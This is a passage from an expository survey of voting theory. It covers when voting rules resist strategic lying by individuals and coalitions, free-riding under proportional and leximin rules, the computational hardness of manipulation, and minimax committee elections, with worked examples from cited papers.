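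The argument fails when people are indifferent between options, because a change can then help one person without hurting the other, as in the example of Ada and Ben with p1 and p2. With three or more options, approval ballots always leave some indifference, because sorting the options into two classes puts at least two in the same class.

The argument fails for coalitions of three, even when everybody has strict views. In an example by Botan and colleagues, five people vote on three propositions by majority. Person 1 rejects only the first, person 2 only the second and person 3 only the third. Persons 4 and 5 reject all three. Every proposition fails by three votes to two, so persons 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the outcome on one proposition. If these three vote for everything, every proposition passes and they each agree with the outcome on two. Since persons 4 and 5 vote against everything,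 a proposition passes only if the other three all vote for it. Each of the three can therefore block a proposition that the other two want, and they all gain by agreeing not to.

Botan and colleagues turned this observation into a general test for propositions that have no logical connection with each other. The test fixes the votes of everybody except three people, who vote on three propositions. A rule that satisfies the earlier conditions is safe against coalitions of up to three if and only if the remaining vote never amounts to requiring all three people, or just one of them, to accept a proposition. Few rules pass this test. Some rules accept a proposition if at least a set number of people do. With four or more people, these all fail unless the number is so extreme that the votes never matter.

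Majority voting among exactly three people with strict views is an exception. If two want a proposition to pass, it passes without any trade, so a joint lie could only change its outcome to one that two of the three dislike. The exception does not hold when people can be indifferent, as the three-person example of Ada, Ben and Cleo shows.

Both papers define group strategyproofness in the weak sense in words, but their formulas are stricter, forbidding any joint lie that benefits even one member of the coalition, whatever happens to the others. A dictatorship would fail this stricter test, since the dictator could vote for a friend's favourite at her own expense. Botan and colleagues nevertheless count dictatorships as group strategyproof, which fits the wording but not the formula. The proofs in both papers also concern lies that benefit everybody in the coalition.

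#### Whether the partners keep their word

Members of a coalition may have reason to break their agreement. In the example with three propositions, person 1 could secretly return to her honest vote against the first. Only that proposition would then fail, and the outcome would match her views on all three. Persons 2 and 3 have the same incentive. If persons 1 and 2 both break the agreement, only the third proposition passes, and person 3 disagrees with the outcome on every proposition, which is worse for her than if nobody had lied.

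Botan and colleagues proved that coalitions that cannot enforce their agreements are unstable under every rule that decides each proposition separately and never counts extra support against a proposition. A member whose lie affects the outcome must be voting against her own view, so she always does better by voting truthfully once the others have lied.

The protection is weaker when people are indifferent. In the example with p1 and p2, person 1 lies only in rounds 2 and 3, where she does not care who wins. Her cost is 0 whether she lies or tells the truth. She therefore has no reason to keep or break her promise, and a little loyalty is enough to hold the coalition together.

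#### Whether trading helps the group

The claim that vote trading never improves the total depends on every round counting equally for everybody. Suppose Ada gets 2 if a library is approved and 1 if a bus route is rejected. Ben gets 2 if the bus route is approved and 1 if the library is rejected. Cleo opposes both. Majority voting rejects both proposals, and Ada and Ben get 1 each. If they agree to support both, both pass, and they get 2 each. This trade lowers the total from 6 to 4 if Cleo gets 2 from each rejection, but raises it from 3 to 4 if she gets only 0.5 from each. Yes-or-no votes do not show how much people care, so the majority's choice may not maximise the total, and a trade can correct it.

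Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about how often trades have this effect. In *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, Jones (2024) recounts that early theorists expected trading to let people with strong feelings prevail over a lukewarm majority. Others soon built examples in which trading lowers total satisfaction, including some in which it leaves everybody worse off.

In Jones's model of vote trading, each voter has a strength of feeling between −1 and 1 on each of two issues, and two voters may swap a vote on one issue for a vote on the other. They know how feelings are distributed in the population but not their partner's feelings. Jones worked out which trades such voters would offer each other and estimated what share of these would raise the group's expected total satisfaction.

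- When most voters felt strongly about both issues, none of the trades helped the group.
- When most voters cared little, about a quarter did.
- When he took the distribution from a survey of American voters on economic inequality and government regulation, the share was about 38.5 per cent.
- With an artificial, highly skewed distribution, it reached about 95 per cent, but the benefit shrank once he allowed all voters to trade at the same time.

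Trading usually hurt the group in his examples because a trade overrides a majority, which benefits the group only if that majority cares little. The voters also traded without knowing all the ballots, whereas a coalition in the round-by-round model knows them and can choose exactly the trades that benefit its members.

### How hard it is to find a joint lie

Even a coalition that knows every ballot may struggle to find a trade that benefits all its members. When the rule minimises total cost, deciding whether such a trade exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the rule only requires counting, so a proposed trade can be checked quickly. Elkind and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it.

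That problem is a version of satisfiability. A formula is a list of clauses, such as "w or x or not y", whose variables can each be true or false. A clause holds if at least one of its entries is true, and the question is whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause hold. The problem remains NP-complete when each clause has at most three entries and each variable occurs at most three times, twice plainly and once with "not". A clause with a single entry fixes the value of its variable, so one can fill in that value and keep only the clauses with two or three entries.

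The translation creates one person for each clause, who together form the coalition, and three outsiders. Each variable gets one round with three projects: "true", "false" and a third that stands for neither. In the round for a variable in her clause, each person in the coalition opposes the third project and the value that makes her clause's entry wrong. If her clause contains "w", she opposes "false" and the third project in the round for w. She opposes nothing in the other variables' rounds. The outsiders oppose "true" and "false" in every variable's round.

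A formula with four clauses shows how this works:

- A: w or x or not y
- B: x or y or not z
- C: not w or y or z
- D: w or not x or z

| Round | Opponents of "true" | Opponents of "false" | Opponents of the third project |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | C and 3 outsiders (4) | A, D and 3 outsiders (5) | A, C, D (3) |
| x | D and 3 outsiders (4) | A, B and 3 outsiders (5) | A, B, D (3) |
| y | A and 3 outsiders (4) | B, C and 3 outsiders (5) | A, B, C (3) |
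| z | B and 3 outsiders (4) | C, D and 3 outsiders (5) | B, C, D (3) |

With honest ballots, the third project wins every round because it has only three opponents. Each member of the coalition opposes it in three rounds, so each has a cost of 3.

The coalition has enough votes to change this. Its four members choose a value for every variable, and in each round they all claim to oppose every project except the one for the chosen value. That project then has three opponents, the outsiders, while the third project has four and the project for the opposite value has seven. The coalition can therefore impose any assignment it likes.

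Under such an assignment, a member's true cost is the number of wrong entries in her clause. If all four variables are true, each clause has one wrong entry, and everybody's cost falls from 3 to 1. If w and x are false and y is true, all three entries of clause A are wrong. Person A's cost stays at 3, so this lie fails. A lie succeeds only if every clause has at least one correct entry, which means that the assignment satisfies the formula.

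A clause with two entries needs an adjustment because its person would have an honest cost of only 2. Elkind and colleagues add a round with a single project that all such people oppose, which unavoidably adds 1 to each person's cost and brings their honest cost to 3. To gain, such a person must reduce their cost to 2, so at least one of their two entries must be correct.

Every successful lie yields a satisfying assignment, even if it leaves the third project in place in some rounds. Each member who opposes "true" or "false" in a round also opposes the third project, so replacing the third project by either value never raises any coalition member's cost. After all such replacements, the outcome is an assignment that gives every member a cost of at most 2 and therefore satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding joint lies would thus solve satisfiability quickly.

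The printed proof gives the number of people as the number of clauses plus four, but it lists only three outsiders. Three fits its statement that "true" and "false" each have four or five opponents, though the argument would also work with four. The proof assumes more than five clauses so that the coalition can always outvote the outsiders. This does not affect the result, since one can solve smaller formulas by trying every assignment.

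In the hard cases in this proof, the coalition includes everybody but three people. Small coalitions have a much easier task. For each round, the members can find which projects they can impose by testing what happens if they all oppose everything else. They can then go through the rounds in order, keeping a list of the combinations of costs they could have reached so far. Three people facing 20 rounds need to track at most 9,261 combinations, because each person's total cost is a whole number from 0 to 20. With 30 people, the limit has 40 digits. For any fixed size of coalition, the work grows only as a power of the number of rounds, so the theorem does not make it hard for three neighbours to plan a trade together.

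The search is also easy if the members can compensate one another with money. They then need only reduce their combined dissatisfaction. In each round, they do this by choosing, from the projects they can impose, the one that the fewest of them truly oppose. *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (2018) reports a similar contrast for committee elections, where manipulation is easy for a coalition that wants to maximise its members' combined satisfaction and hard for one that wants to do its best for its least satisfied member. In the round-by-round model, the difficulty comes from having to leave every member better off without side payments.

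## Many decisions at once: protecting the worst-off

When a group maximises total satisfaction over many rounds, a profitable lie takes at least two people, but one person is enough when the group maximises the satisfaction of its least satisfied member. Elkind and colleagues prove the second claim with an example of three people and two rounds. In round 1, Ada, Ben and Cleo all approve only p. In round 2, Ada approves only a, Ben only b and Cleo only c.

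Every optimal outcome has p in round 1, which gives everybody at least 1. Any other choice in round 1 satisfies nobody, and round 2 can satisfy only one of the three. Suppose the rule then chooses b, so Ada's satisfaction is 1. She could instead claim to approve only d in round 1, an option nobody likes. Ben and Cleo still need p, because round 2 cannot satisfy both of them, so Ada appears to need a. The only outcome that appears to give everybody at least 1 is p followed by a, so the rule must choose it, and her true satisfaction rises to 2.

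No tie-breaking rule prevents this, because at least two people miss out in round 2 whatever the rule chooses, and each of them can tell the same lie. A lottery over the optimal outcomes does not prevent it either, because at least two people are not certain to get their option in round 2, and each can make it certain by lying. The same lie works under leximin and Nash welfare, since both avoid leaving anyone at 0 whenever they can.

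Ada gains by making Ben worse off, and the lowest true satisfaction is still 1. Two people who lie independently can do more damage. If Ada and Cleo both claim to approve only d in round 1, the only outcome that seems to satisfy everybody is d followed by b. Ada and Cleo then get nothing, although honesty would have given each at least 1.

The example also covers burdens, because approving one option is equivalent to opposing all the others. Elkind and colleagues give a separate example for burdens, but it contains a slip. The lie in it leaves several outcomes tied, and some of them are worse for the liar than the outcome of honesty. The approval example, translated into burdens, proves the same result.

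### A lie that works whatever the others report

Ada needed to know how Ben and Cleo would vote. A weaker standard than strategyproofness rules out only obvious manipulations, which are lies that improve a person's best or worst case. Elkind and colleagues show that every deterministic rule for the worst-off objective fails even this standard.

Their example has two people, two rounds, and options a and b. Suppose that neither Ada nor Ben approves anything in round 1, and that in round 2 Ada approves only a and Ben only b. One of them must end up with 0. Suppose the rule chooses a in round 2.

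Now suppose that Ada likes both options in round 1. If she says so and Ben's ballots are unchanged, round 1 is sure to satisfy her, so the rule must choose b in round 2 to give Ben something, and her satisfaction is 1. If she leaves her round 1 ballot blank instead, the ballots are the original ones, the rule chooses a, and her true satisfaction is 2. She also gets 2 from this lie whatever other ballots Ben submits. If he approves something in round 1, the rule can satisfy him there and must choose a in round 2 to satisfy her. If he approves nothing in round 1 but approves a in round 2, the rule also chooses a. The lie therefore raises her worst case from 1 to 2, the maximum. If the rule had favoured Ben in the original tie, he could have used the same lie.

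A blank ballot is powerful because the voter is in effect claiming that no option in that round could please them. Elkind and colleagues argue that someone with no opinion on a round is better understood as approving every option. If everybody must approve at least one option in every round, the worst-off objective is not obviously manipulable under a suitable tie-breaking rule. Among the outcomes with the highest minimum, this rule selects the one that is best for person 1, breaking any remaining ties in favour of person 2, and so on.

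An honest person's best case is then perfect, because the others may share her preferences. To show that no lie improves her worst case, the proof changes the honest ballots into the false ones in two stages.

- She first adds the options that she dislikes but wants to claim. This never helps her, whatever the others report. If the resulting outcome truly leaves her among the least satisfied, the honest optimum has a minimum at least as high, so honesty serves her at least as well. If it leaves her above the minimum, the order of people settles the choice, and her additions cannot turn that order to her advantage.
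- She then drops options that she likes, one at a time. Suppose she drops p in some round but keeps another option she likes, q. For any ballots of the others that led to a bad result for her before, exchange p and q on their ballots for that round. The rule now produces an equally bad or worse result, so her worst case has not improved.

The second stage needs q to exist, and a blank ballot removes it.

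Some lies still benefit the liar. In the three-person example, everybody approves exactly one option in every round, and Ada's lie still works. But she can no longer be sure it will work without information about the others' approvals. Suppose Ben and Cleo both approve only d in round 1 and only b in round 2, and Ada comes last in the order. If she is honest, she gets 1. If she claims to approve d, the rule counts her as satisfied in round 1 and chooses d and then b, so she gets 0.

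### Free-riding

Ada's lie in the three-person example is a case of free-riding. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) examines how far different rules allow it. Under the paper's definition, a person can free-ride on a round if she truly approves the winning option and it would still win if she submitted a ballot without it. The definition does not require her to gain, so we can ask how often free-riding benefits the person who does it.

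They consider two families of rules that lie between the total and the worst-off objectives.

An *order-weighted-average* rule lists everybody's satisfaction from lowest to highest, multiplies each number by a weight that depends on its place in the list, and adds up the results. Equal weights give the total objective. A weight of 1 for the lowest place and 0 for all others gives the worst-off objective. Leximin also belongs to the family, and with n people and k rounds it can be obtained by making each weight 1/(kn) of the one before. Fewer than n people come after any given place in the list, and each of them can lose at most k, so their combined losses, once weighted, are always smaller than the weighted value of a gain of 1 at that place.

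A *Thiele* rule, named after the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele, uses a non-increasing sequence of numbers f(1), f(2), f(3), …. A person who approves the outcome in s rounds contributes f(1) + … + f(s) to the score. If every f(i) is 1, the score is the total objective. If f(i) = 1/i, the rule is called proportional approval voting, and the first round whose outcome a person approves counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3.

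Lackner and colleagues compare the rules for a group of 100 people over four rounds. In every round, 66 people approve only a, 33 approve only b, and one approves only c.

| Rule | Outcome | Satisfaction of the 66 | Of the 33 | Of the one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total objective | a, a, a, a | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | a, a, a, b | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leximin | a, a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
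| Worst-off objective | for example a, b, c, c | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Any outcome that contains all three options is acceptable under the worst-off objective alone, including one that gives a single person half of the rounds.

The total objective is immune to free-riding because it decides each round separately. Every other Thiele rule is vulnerable because its numbers f(i) fall at some point, so a person who appears to have fewer satisfying rounds has more influence on the next one. For example, four people use proportional approval voting over two rounds. Everybody approves a in round 1. In round 2, persons 1 and 2 approve b, persons 3 and 4 approve a, and the tie-break favours a. If everybody is honest, a wins both rounds. If person 1 claims to approve only b in round 1, a still wins that round, but in round 2 her vote counts 1 instead of 1/2. Then b beats a by 1.5 to 1, and her true satisfaction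 rises from 1 to 2.

Lackner and colleagues state the same result for order-weighted averages, where only equal weights are immune. Their proof assumes that the lowest satisfaction gets more weight than the highest, as it does in any rule meant to protect the worst-off.

### Whether free-riding can backfire

Under leximin, a free-rider never ends up worse off than if she had been honest. Suppose Ada withdraws her approval from an option that wins anyway, and the outcome changes from w to v. The option wins in both, so the lie lowers her reported satisfaction by 1 in each. If v were truly worse for her than w, this loss would count more in v, because leximin gives more weight to people who have less. The lie would then lower the rule's evaluation of v at least as much as that of w, so the rule would still choose w.

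Lackner and colleagues prove this for leximin and leave open whether it holds for other rules that optimise over all the rounds at once. The argument also works for every Thiele rule, where the lost unit is worth f(s) to a person with satisfaction s, and f never increases. It works for the worst-off objective too if a fixed order of outcomes breaks ties. If the lie lowers the minimum in w, Ada is at that minimum, and she is even lower in v. The argument fails for order-weighted averages in general, because the weight of the lost unit depends on how many people are worse off than she is.

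This protection holds only while the popular option still wins. When Ada and Cleo both denied supporting p, p lost and both were worse off.

Many groups cannot optimise over all rounds at once because the decisions arise one after another. *Sequential* versions of these rules go through the rounds in order and each time choose the option that gives the highest score so far. Free-riding can backfire under these versions. The table gives an example by Lackner and colleagues for the sequential worst-off rule, with ties broken in favour of a. Person 1 free-rides on round 2 by claiming to approve only b.

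| Round | Persons 1 to 5 approve | Winner if all are honest | Winner if person 1 free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, b, b, a, a | a | a |
| 2 | a, a, a, a, a | a | a |
| 3 | b, a, a, b, b | a | b |
| 4 | b, b, c, a, a | b | a |
| 5 | b, a, b, b, b | b | a |

If everybody is honest, person 1 is the only one at the bottom after round 3, so the rule gives her b in round 4. It gives her b again in round 5 because b raises everyone who is behind, so she is satisfied in three rounds in total. If she free-rides, the rule compensates her in round 3 instead of round 4. Persons 1, 2 and 3 then share last place, and no option in round 4 or round 5 satisfies all three, so the minimum cannot rise. The tie-break selects a both times, and she is satisfied in only two rounds.

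Cases like this exist for every sequential Thiele rule except the total objective, and for a large class of sequential order-weighted averages. Lackner and colleagues do not know whether any sequential order-weighted average with unequal weights avoids them.

#### How often it backfires

To estimate the risk, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 rounds and four options per round. They placed voters and options at random on a square. The voters kept their positions throughout, but the options changed each round. Each voter approved the nearest option and any other at most 20 per cent further away. For every voter and every round, they checked whether she could free-ride on that round alone and how this affected her satisfaction over the whole series.

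They defined a voter's risk as the share of cases in which free-riding lowered her satisfaction, out of all cases in which it changed her satisfaction. The average risk was 3.7 per cent under sequential proportional approval voting and 17.2 per cent under sequential leximin. Under rules closer to leximin, more voters could gain by free-riding, and more could hurt themselves. Both outcomes became rarer with more voters, since a single ballot mattered less, and more common with more rounds.

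Lackner and colleagues conclude that the risk of losing is large enough to make free-riding less tempting. Their figures for proportional approval voting hardly support this, since a free-rider whose lie made any difference gained about 26 times as often as she lost. Even under leximin, she gained nearly five times as often. The simulation covers only people who free-ride once, and it does not measure how much they win or lose. In a small group, another deterrent that Lackner and colleagues mention may matter more. If Ada's friends know that she loves the restaurant she voted against, they will notice her lie.

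#### How hard it is to do well

A person who wants to free-ride has to predict the outcome. When a rule optimises over all rounds at once, deciding whether a given option wins a given round is NP-hard for every Thiele rule except the total objective, and for order-weighted averages whose weights never increase and are not all equal. Even if she knows the winner, for example because it is overwhelmingly popular, working out whether it would still win without her vote is computationally hard for the Thiele rules and for broad classes of order-weighted averages.

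Sequential rules are quick to run, so a person who knows all the ballots can easily check what happens if she free-rides in one particular round. But deciding whether some pattern of free-riding across the whole series of rounds would raise her satisfaction is NP-complete for both sequential proportional approval voting and the sequential worst-off rule.

The proof for the former translates satisfiability into a series of votes. Each variable gets three rounds. If the liar free-rides on the first, she wins the second and loses the third; otherwise, she loses the second and wins the third. Her satisfaction is the same either way, but other people's satisfaction differs, and that difference encodes whether the variable is true or false. She wins a final round only if the encoded values make every clause true.

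These results are more informative about free-riding as a shortcut than about lying in general. As Lackner and colleagues point out, free-riding is appealing because it is simple, and someone who can solve NP-hard problems has no reason to limit herself to it.

### Two layers of hardness

Under the worst-off objective, even finding the best outcome is computationally hard. Elkind and colleagues prove this by reduction from satisfiability. Each variable becomes a round with the options "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a person. For each variable in her clause, she approves the option that would make the clause true, and she approves nothing in the other rounds. Every person can be satisfied at least once exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

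Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible minimum, because such a method would have to distinguish a minimum of 0 from a minimum of 1.

Whether blank ballots are allowed matters here too. Suppose each round has two options and everybody approves at least one of them. Then in each round, at least half of the people not yet satisfied approve the same option, and the group can choose it. The number of unsatisfied people falls by at least half each round, so ten rounds are enough to satisfy each of 1,000 people at least once. With many options, the problem is NP-complete again, even if everybody approves exactly one option in each round.

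For burdens, Elkind and colleagues found that the problem is easy if no project has more than one opponent, but NP-complete if projects can have two. In both models, the problem stays manageable for small groups, because for any fixed number of people the computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of rounds and options.

A liar faces a further difficulty, because she must find ballots that lead to a best outcome that suits her, and the best outcome is already hard to compute. This is why, for burdens, a single liar's search is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Elkind and colleagues start their proof from the problem of deciding, for a formula whose variables form two sets, X and Y, whether some choice of values for X leaves no values for Y that make the formula true. In the translation, the liar chooses the values for X through her false ballots, and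 the rule in effect searches for values for Y.

Suppose there are five variables in Y, and call the liar Ada. There is one person for each clause, and a further person, Ben.

1. Each variable in Y has a round in which Ada and Ben oppose every available project. Both therefore have a cost of at least 5.
2. In two more rounds, the rule must choose between a project that Ada opposes and one that Ben opposes. The fairest solution is one each, so the largest cost is at least 6. With honest ballots the rule can achieve 6, and Ada's cost is 6.
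3. Some filler rounds give each clause person a cost of 3, because the alternative in those rounds is a project that Ada opposes.
4. One round contains a harmless project that nobody opposes. Ada falsely opposes it. To keep her reported cost at 6, the rule must now choose a project that all the clause people oppose, and their cost rises to 4.
5. Each variable in X has a round with a "true" project, a "false" project and a third one that Ada really opposes. She falsely opposes either "true" or "false" as well. Only one project is left that would not raise her reported cost, so she has fixed the variable's value.
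6. Each clause has three entries, and its person bears a cost of 1 for every entry that is wrong. She can bear two without exceeding 6. The rule can therefore keep the largest cost at 6 only if some values for Y, together with Ada's values for X, make at least one entry in every clause correct.

If no such values for Y exist, the largest cost has to be at least 7. This suits Ada. The rule can now let Ben bear both of the rounds in step 2, which gives him 7. If the tie-breaking rule puts her first, it does so, and her true cost falls from 6 to 5. The proof also checks that she has no other way to gain. (The printed construction mixes up a few labels, including the liar's in step 4, but this does not affect the argument.)

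Ada's lie therefore succeeds only if every possible reply fails, so even checking that a given lie works is hard. But the theorem is about the hardest cases. In the three-person example with p, a, b and c, Ada could spot her lie immediately, and hiding support for something that is bound to win takes no calculation.

### Dividing people into groups of friends

The same contrast between the two objectives appears when an organiser divides people into a fixed number of groups, k, such as work teams or school classes. In *The Complexity of Manipulation of k-Coalitional Games on Graphs*, Barr, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) assume that each person names her friends, that friendship need not be mutual, and that her satisfaction is the number of her friends in her group. She can lie by hiding friends or inventing them.

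Here the total objective is not strategyproof, unlike in the round-by-round model. Suppose Ada names only Ben, Dan names only Cleo, and Ben and Cleo name each other. The organiser must split them into two groups. Isolating either Ada or Dan breaks one friendship, and every other division breaks more. If the tie-break isolates Ada, she can gain by falsely naming Cleo as well. Isolating her would then break two reported friendships, so the organiser isolates Dan instead, and Ada joins Ben. The argument that the total objective is strategyproof over many rounds does not apply here, because where one person goes affects who can be with whom.

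Under the worst-off objective, the organiser maximises the number of friends that the least satisfied person has in her group. Inventing friends never helps the liar, as Barr and colleagues recall from earlier work, but hiding them can, so a person can gain by looking deprived, as in the rounds model. Barr and colleagues proved that deciding whether any lie helps is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as establishing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Deciding whether one particular lie helps is also coNP-hard.

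In their construction, the liar has eight friends, of whom seven belong to one close circle and the eighth to another.

- If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the organiser can give everybody at least eight friends, so the liar already has all of his.
- If it has none, the best possible minimum is 7. The organiser achieves it by putting the liar and his circle in one group and everybody else in the other, which separates him from his eighth friend.
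- In this second case, he can hide two friends from the circle. He now appears to have six, so the best possible minimum is 6, and the organiser reaches it only by putting all six with him. The two hidden friends come along because the circle must stay together, and he gets all eight.

The lie therefore works exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied, and anyone who could check the lie quickly could settle that question quickly.

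Under the total objective, a person can quickly check whether a lie would help her. Keeping as many friendships as possible within groups means breaking as few as possible, which is a well-studied problem about cutting networks. For a fixed number of groups, the number of best divisions grows only as a power of the number of people, and a fast method can list them all. She can list the best divisions for her honest report and for the false one, then compare how many friends she would have in her group in each case.

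She has a huge number of possible reports to search for the best lie. Barr and colleagues suspect that finding it is hard but could not prove this, and the question appears to be still open. Their method is fast when only a few friendships need to be broken. They tested it on 368 cases from samples of the Twitter follower network, with 5 to 25 people and two groups. Inventing friends could improve the liar's worst result among the tied best divisions in about a third of the cases, whereas hiding friends did so in about 0.5 per cent. With 25 people, trying every possible lie exceeded the one-hour limit in 86 per cent of cases, and their method exceeded it in 20 per cent.

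Some of these lies help the liar without lowering the true value of the organiser's objective. Barr and colleagues call them *socially aware*. For example, when Ada falsely names Cleo, the organiser isolates Dan, which is also one of the best divisions under the true friendships. Under the total objective with a fixed number of groups, a fast method finds the best socially aware lie. Under the worst-off objective, even deciding whether one exists is coNP-hard. In the experiments, between 50 and 90 per cent of the cases with a profitable lie also had a socially aware one, depending on the size of the group.

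## Electing a committee or funding projects within a budget

Candidates for a committee compete for the same seats, whereas a group filling twelve monthly slots can choose for each month separately. Suppose a group elects exactly k candidates, each voter submits one approval ballot, and her satisfaction is the number of winners she approves. Electing the k candidates with the most approvals then maximises total satisfaction. A fixed order of the candidates settles ties for the last seats.

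This rule is strategyproof. A voter can turn her honest ballot into any false one by adding candidates she dislikes and dropping ones she likes, one at a time. If adding a disliked candidate changes the committee, that candidate replaces someone else. If dropping a liked candidate changes it, that candidate is replaced, at best by another she likes. So no step raises the number of winners she likes.

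With one seat, the rule is also group strategyproof, but with several seats it is not. Suppose five voters elect a committee of three. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve only a, b and c respectively, while voters 4 and 5 both approve d, e and f. If everyone votes honestly, d, e and f win by two approvals to one. If the first three voters all approve a, b and c, those candidates win by three approvals to two, and each of the three voters gets one approved winner instead of none. Total satisfaction falls from 6 to 3. Neither outcome depends on a tie, so no tie-breaking rule can prevent this. As in vote trading across rounds, each member helps the others choose between candidates she is indifferent about, but here a single ballot is enough because it fills several seats. Two voters can do the same with two seats if the tie-breaking order favours their candidates.

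### Minimising the largest distance

When everyone voted honestly, three of those five voters got a committee with nobody they approved of. To avoid such results, Brams, Kilgour and Sanver proposed the *minimax* rule. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of approved candidates who are left off the committee plus the number of unapproved candidates who are on it. The minimax rule elects the committee whose largest distance from any ballot is as small as possible.

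Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis (2010), in *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting*, compare the two rules on four ballots for two seats.

| Committee | Voter 1 approves a, b, e | Voter 2 approves a, b | Voter 3 approves a, b, c, d | Voter 4 approves c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b (most approvals) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| a, c (minimax) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

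For a voter who approves s candidates, the distance is s + k minus twice the number of winners she approves, so she prefers a closer committee exactly when it contains more candidates she approves. But comparing voters by distance can give a different result from comparing them by the number of winners they approve. Suppose there are two seats, one voter approves only a, and another approves b, c, d, e and f. The worst-off objective gives each voter one seat. The minimax rule gives both seats to the second voter's candidates, because her ballot is so long that her distance is at least 3 even when she approves both winners.

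The minimax rule is open to two kinds of lie. The first is free-riding. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve {a, b}, {b, c} and {b} respectively, and there are two seats. The committees {a, b} and {b, c} tie, each at a largest distance of 2 from any ballot. If the rule elects {a, b}, voter 2 can report only {c}. This puts {a, b} at distance 3 from her ballot, so {b, c} wins and she gets both her candidates instead of one. If the tie-break favours {b, c}, voter 1 can do the same by reporting {a}. These lies also work if the group maximises the smallest number of approved winners, or uses leximin or Nash welfare.

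The second kind of lie adds candidates to a ballot. *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting* (LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, 2007) gives an example with two seats and the ballots {c, d}, {d, e}, {c, d, e}, {e}, {a, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, e}. The minimax rule elects {d, e} or {c, e}, and either way voter 1 gets one winner she likes. If she also approves a and b, who each have only one other supporter, both of those committees are at distance 4 from her ballot. The rule then elects {c, d}, exactly the committee she wanted. This tactic carries little risk, because candidates whom almost everybody else opposes are unlikely to win.

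Finding the minimax committee is NP-hard, but in practice this is a smaller obstacle than dishonest voting. LeGrand and colleagues tested a simple search on ballots from the Game Theory Society's 2003 council election, in which 161 voters elected 12 of 24 candidates. The search repeatedly swaps up to two members if this reduces the committee's largest distance from any ballot, and it found an optimal committee in all 5,000 runs. The committee with the most approvals had a largest distance about 21 per cent above the minimum. *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting* (Byrka and Sornat, 2014) gives a method that, for any fixed margin of error, finds a committee within that margin of the optimum in polynomial time.

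#### What a strategyproof rule can achieve

No exact minimax rule is strategyproof, so researchers study how closely a strategyproof rule can approximate one. They usually measure this by the *approximation ratio*, the worst-case ratio of the rule's maximum distance to D, the smallest maximum distance possible.

LeGrand and colleagues start from a crude rule that picks one voter in advance and elects a committee as close as possible to her ballot. Nobody else can influence the result, and she gets one of her best committees, so nobody can gain by lying. Let D be the minimax committee's largest distance from any ballot. The elected committee is within D of the chosen voter's ballot, her ballot is within D of the minimax committee, and the minimax committee is within D of every other ballot. The elected committee is therefore within 3D of every ballot, so the ratio is at most 3.

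Caragiannis and colleagues showed that this guarantee does not require a dictatorship. The rule that elects the k most approved candidates, breaking ties in a fixed order, has a ratio of at most 3 − 2/(k + 1). The proof uses only the fact that this rule is efficient, meaning that no other committee is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

1. Two committees of size k differ on at most 2k candidates, so the elected committee is within D + 2k of every ballot. If D is at least k + 1, this is at most 3 − 2/(k + 1) times D.
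2. If D is smaller and the elected committee is not itself optimal, efficiency implies that somebody is closer to it than to the minimax committee. For a given ballot, distances to committees of the same size differ by even numbers, so her distance to the elected committee is at most D − 2.
3. Going from the elected committee to her ballot, then to the minimax committee, then to any other ballot covers a distance of at most (D − 2) + D + D. This gives a ratio of 3 − 2/D, which is below 3 − 2/(k + 1).

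With one seat, the ratio is 2, and no strategyproof rule can do better. Suppose voter 1 approves {a, b, c}, voter 2 approves {d, e, f}, and the rule elects a. If voter 1 approved only a, the rule would still have to elect a, or she would gain by claiming to approve b and c as well. Voter 2 is then at distance 4, although electing d would put both voters at distance 2. For more seats, Caragiannis and colleagues proved only that a strategyproof rule's ratio is at least 2 − 2/(k + 1). With ten seats, the best strategyproof ratio therefore lies between 1.82 and 2.82.

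Group strategyproofness doesn't require a worse ratio, but the known method is again dictatorial. Voter 1 narrows the possible committees to those closest to her ballot, voter 2 narrows these to the ones closest to hers, and so on. This rule is group strategyproof and efficient, so it also has the ratio 3 − 2/(k + 1).

#### Coalitions that include indifferent voters

Strong group strategyproofness, which also rules out manipulations where some of the colluding voters help but gain nothing, is far more demanding. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that no strongly group strategyproof rule is *unanimous* when at least two candidates must lose. A rule is unanimous if it elects a committee whenever all ballots name exactly that committee. A rule that is not unanimous can fail to elect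 a committee at distance 0 from every voter, so its approximation ratio for minimax is infinite. The proof settled a question open since 2010.

The proof derives the result from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For one seat and three candidates, it goes as follows.

1. A unanimous, strongly group strategyproof rule must be efficient. If another committee were better for somebody and worse for nobody, all voters could report it, and unanimity would deliver it.
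2. Replace a person who ranks x above y above z by two approval voters, one who approves {x} and one who approves {x, y}. If the person could gain by misreporting her ranking, say by changing the winner from z to y, the second approval voter would gain and the first would lose nothing. Strong group strategyproofness forbids this, so the rule must be strategyproof for rankings.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one person's favourite then always wins. Call the approval voter who names only that favourite Ada. When she reports {x}, x wins, and when she reports {y}, y wins.
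4. Now suppose Ada likes both x and y, while Ben likes only x and Cleo likes only y. If x does not win, Ada can report {x} to help Ben. If x wins, she can report {y} to help Cleo. She loses nothing either way.

For larger committees, the proof adds candidates whom everybody approves and who must therefore fill the other seats.

The result applies whenever a fixed number of candidates must be chosen from several people's yes-or-no judgements, as when assessors mark applicants and a school admits exactly k of them. It requires that voters be allowed to approve more or fewer than k candidates. If every voter must like exactly k, a dictatorship is strongly group strategyproof, because the dictator has a single best committee and cannot help another voter without hurting herself.

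### Between the total and the worst-off

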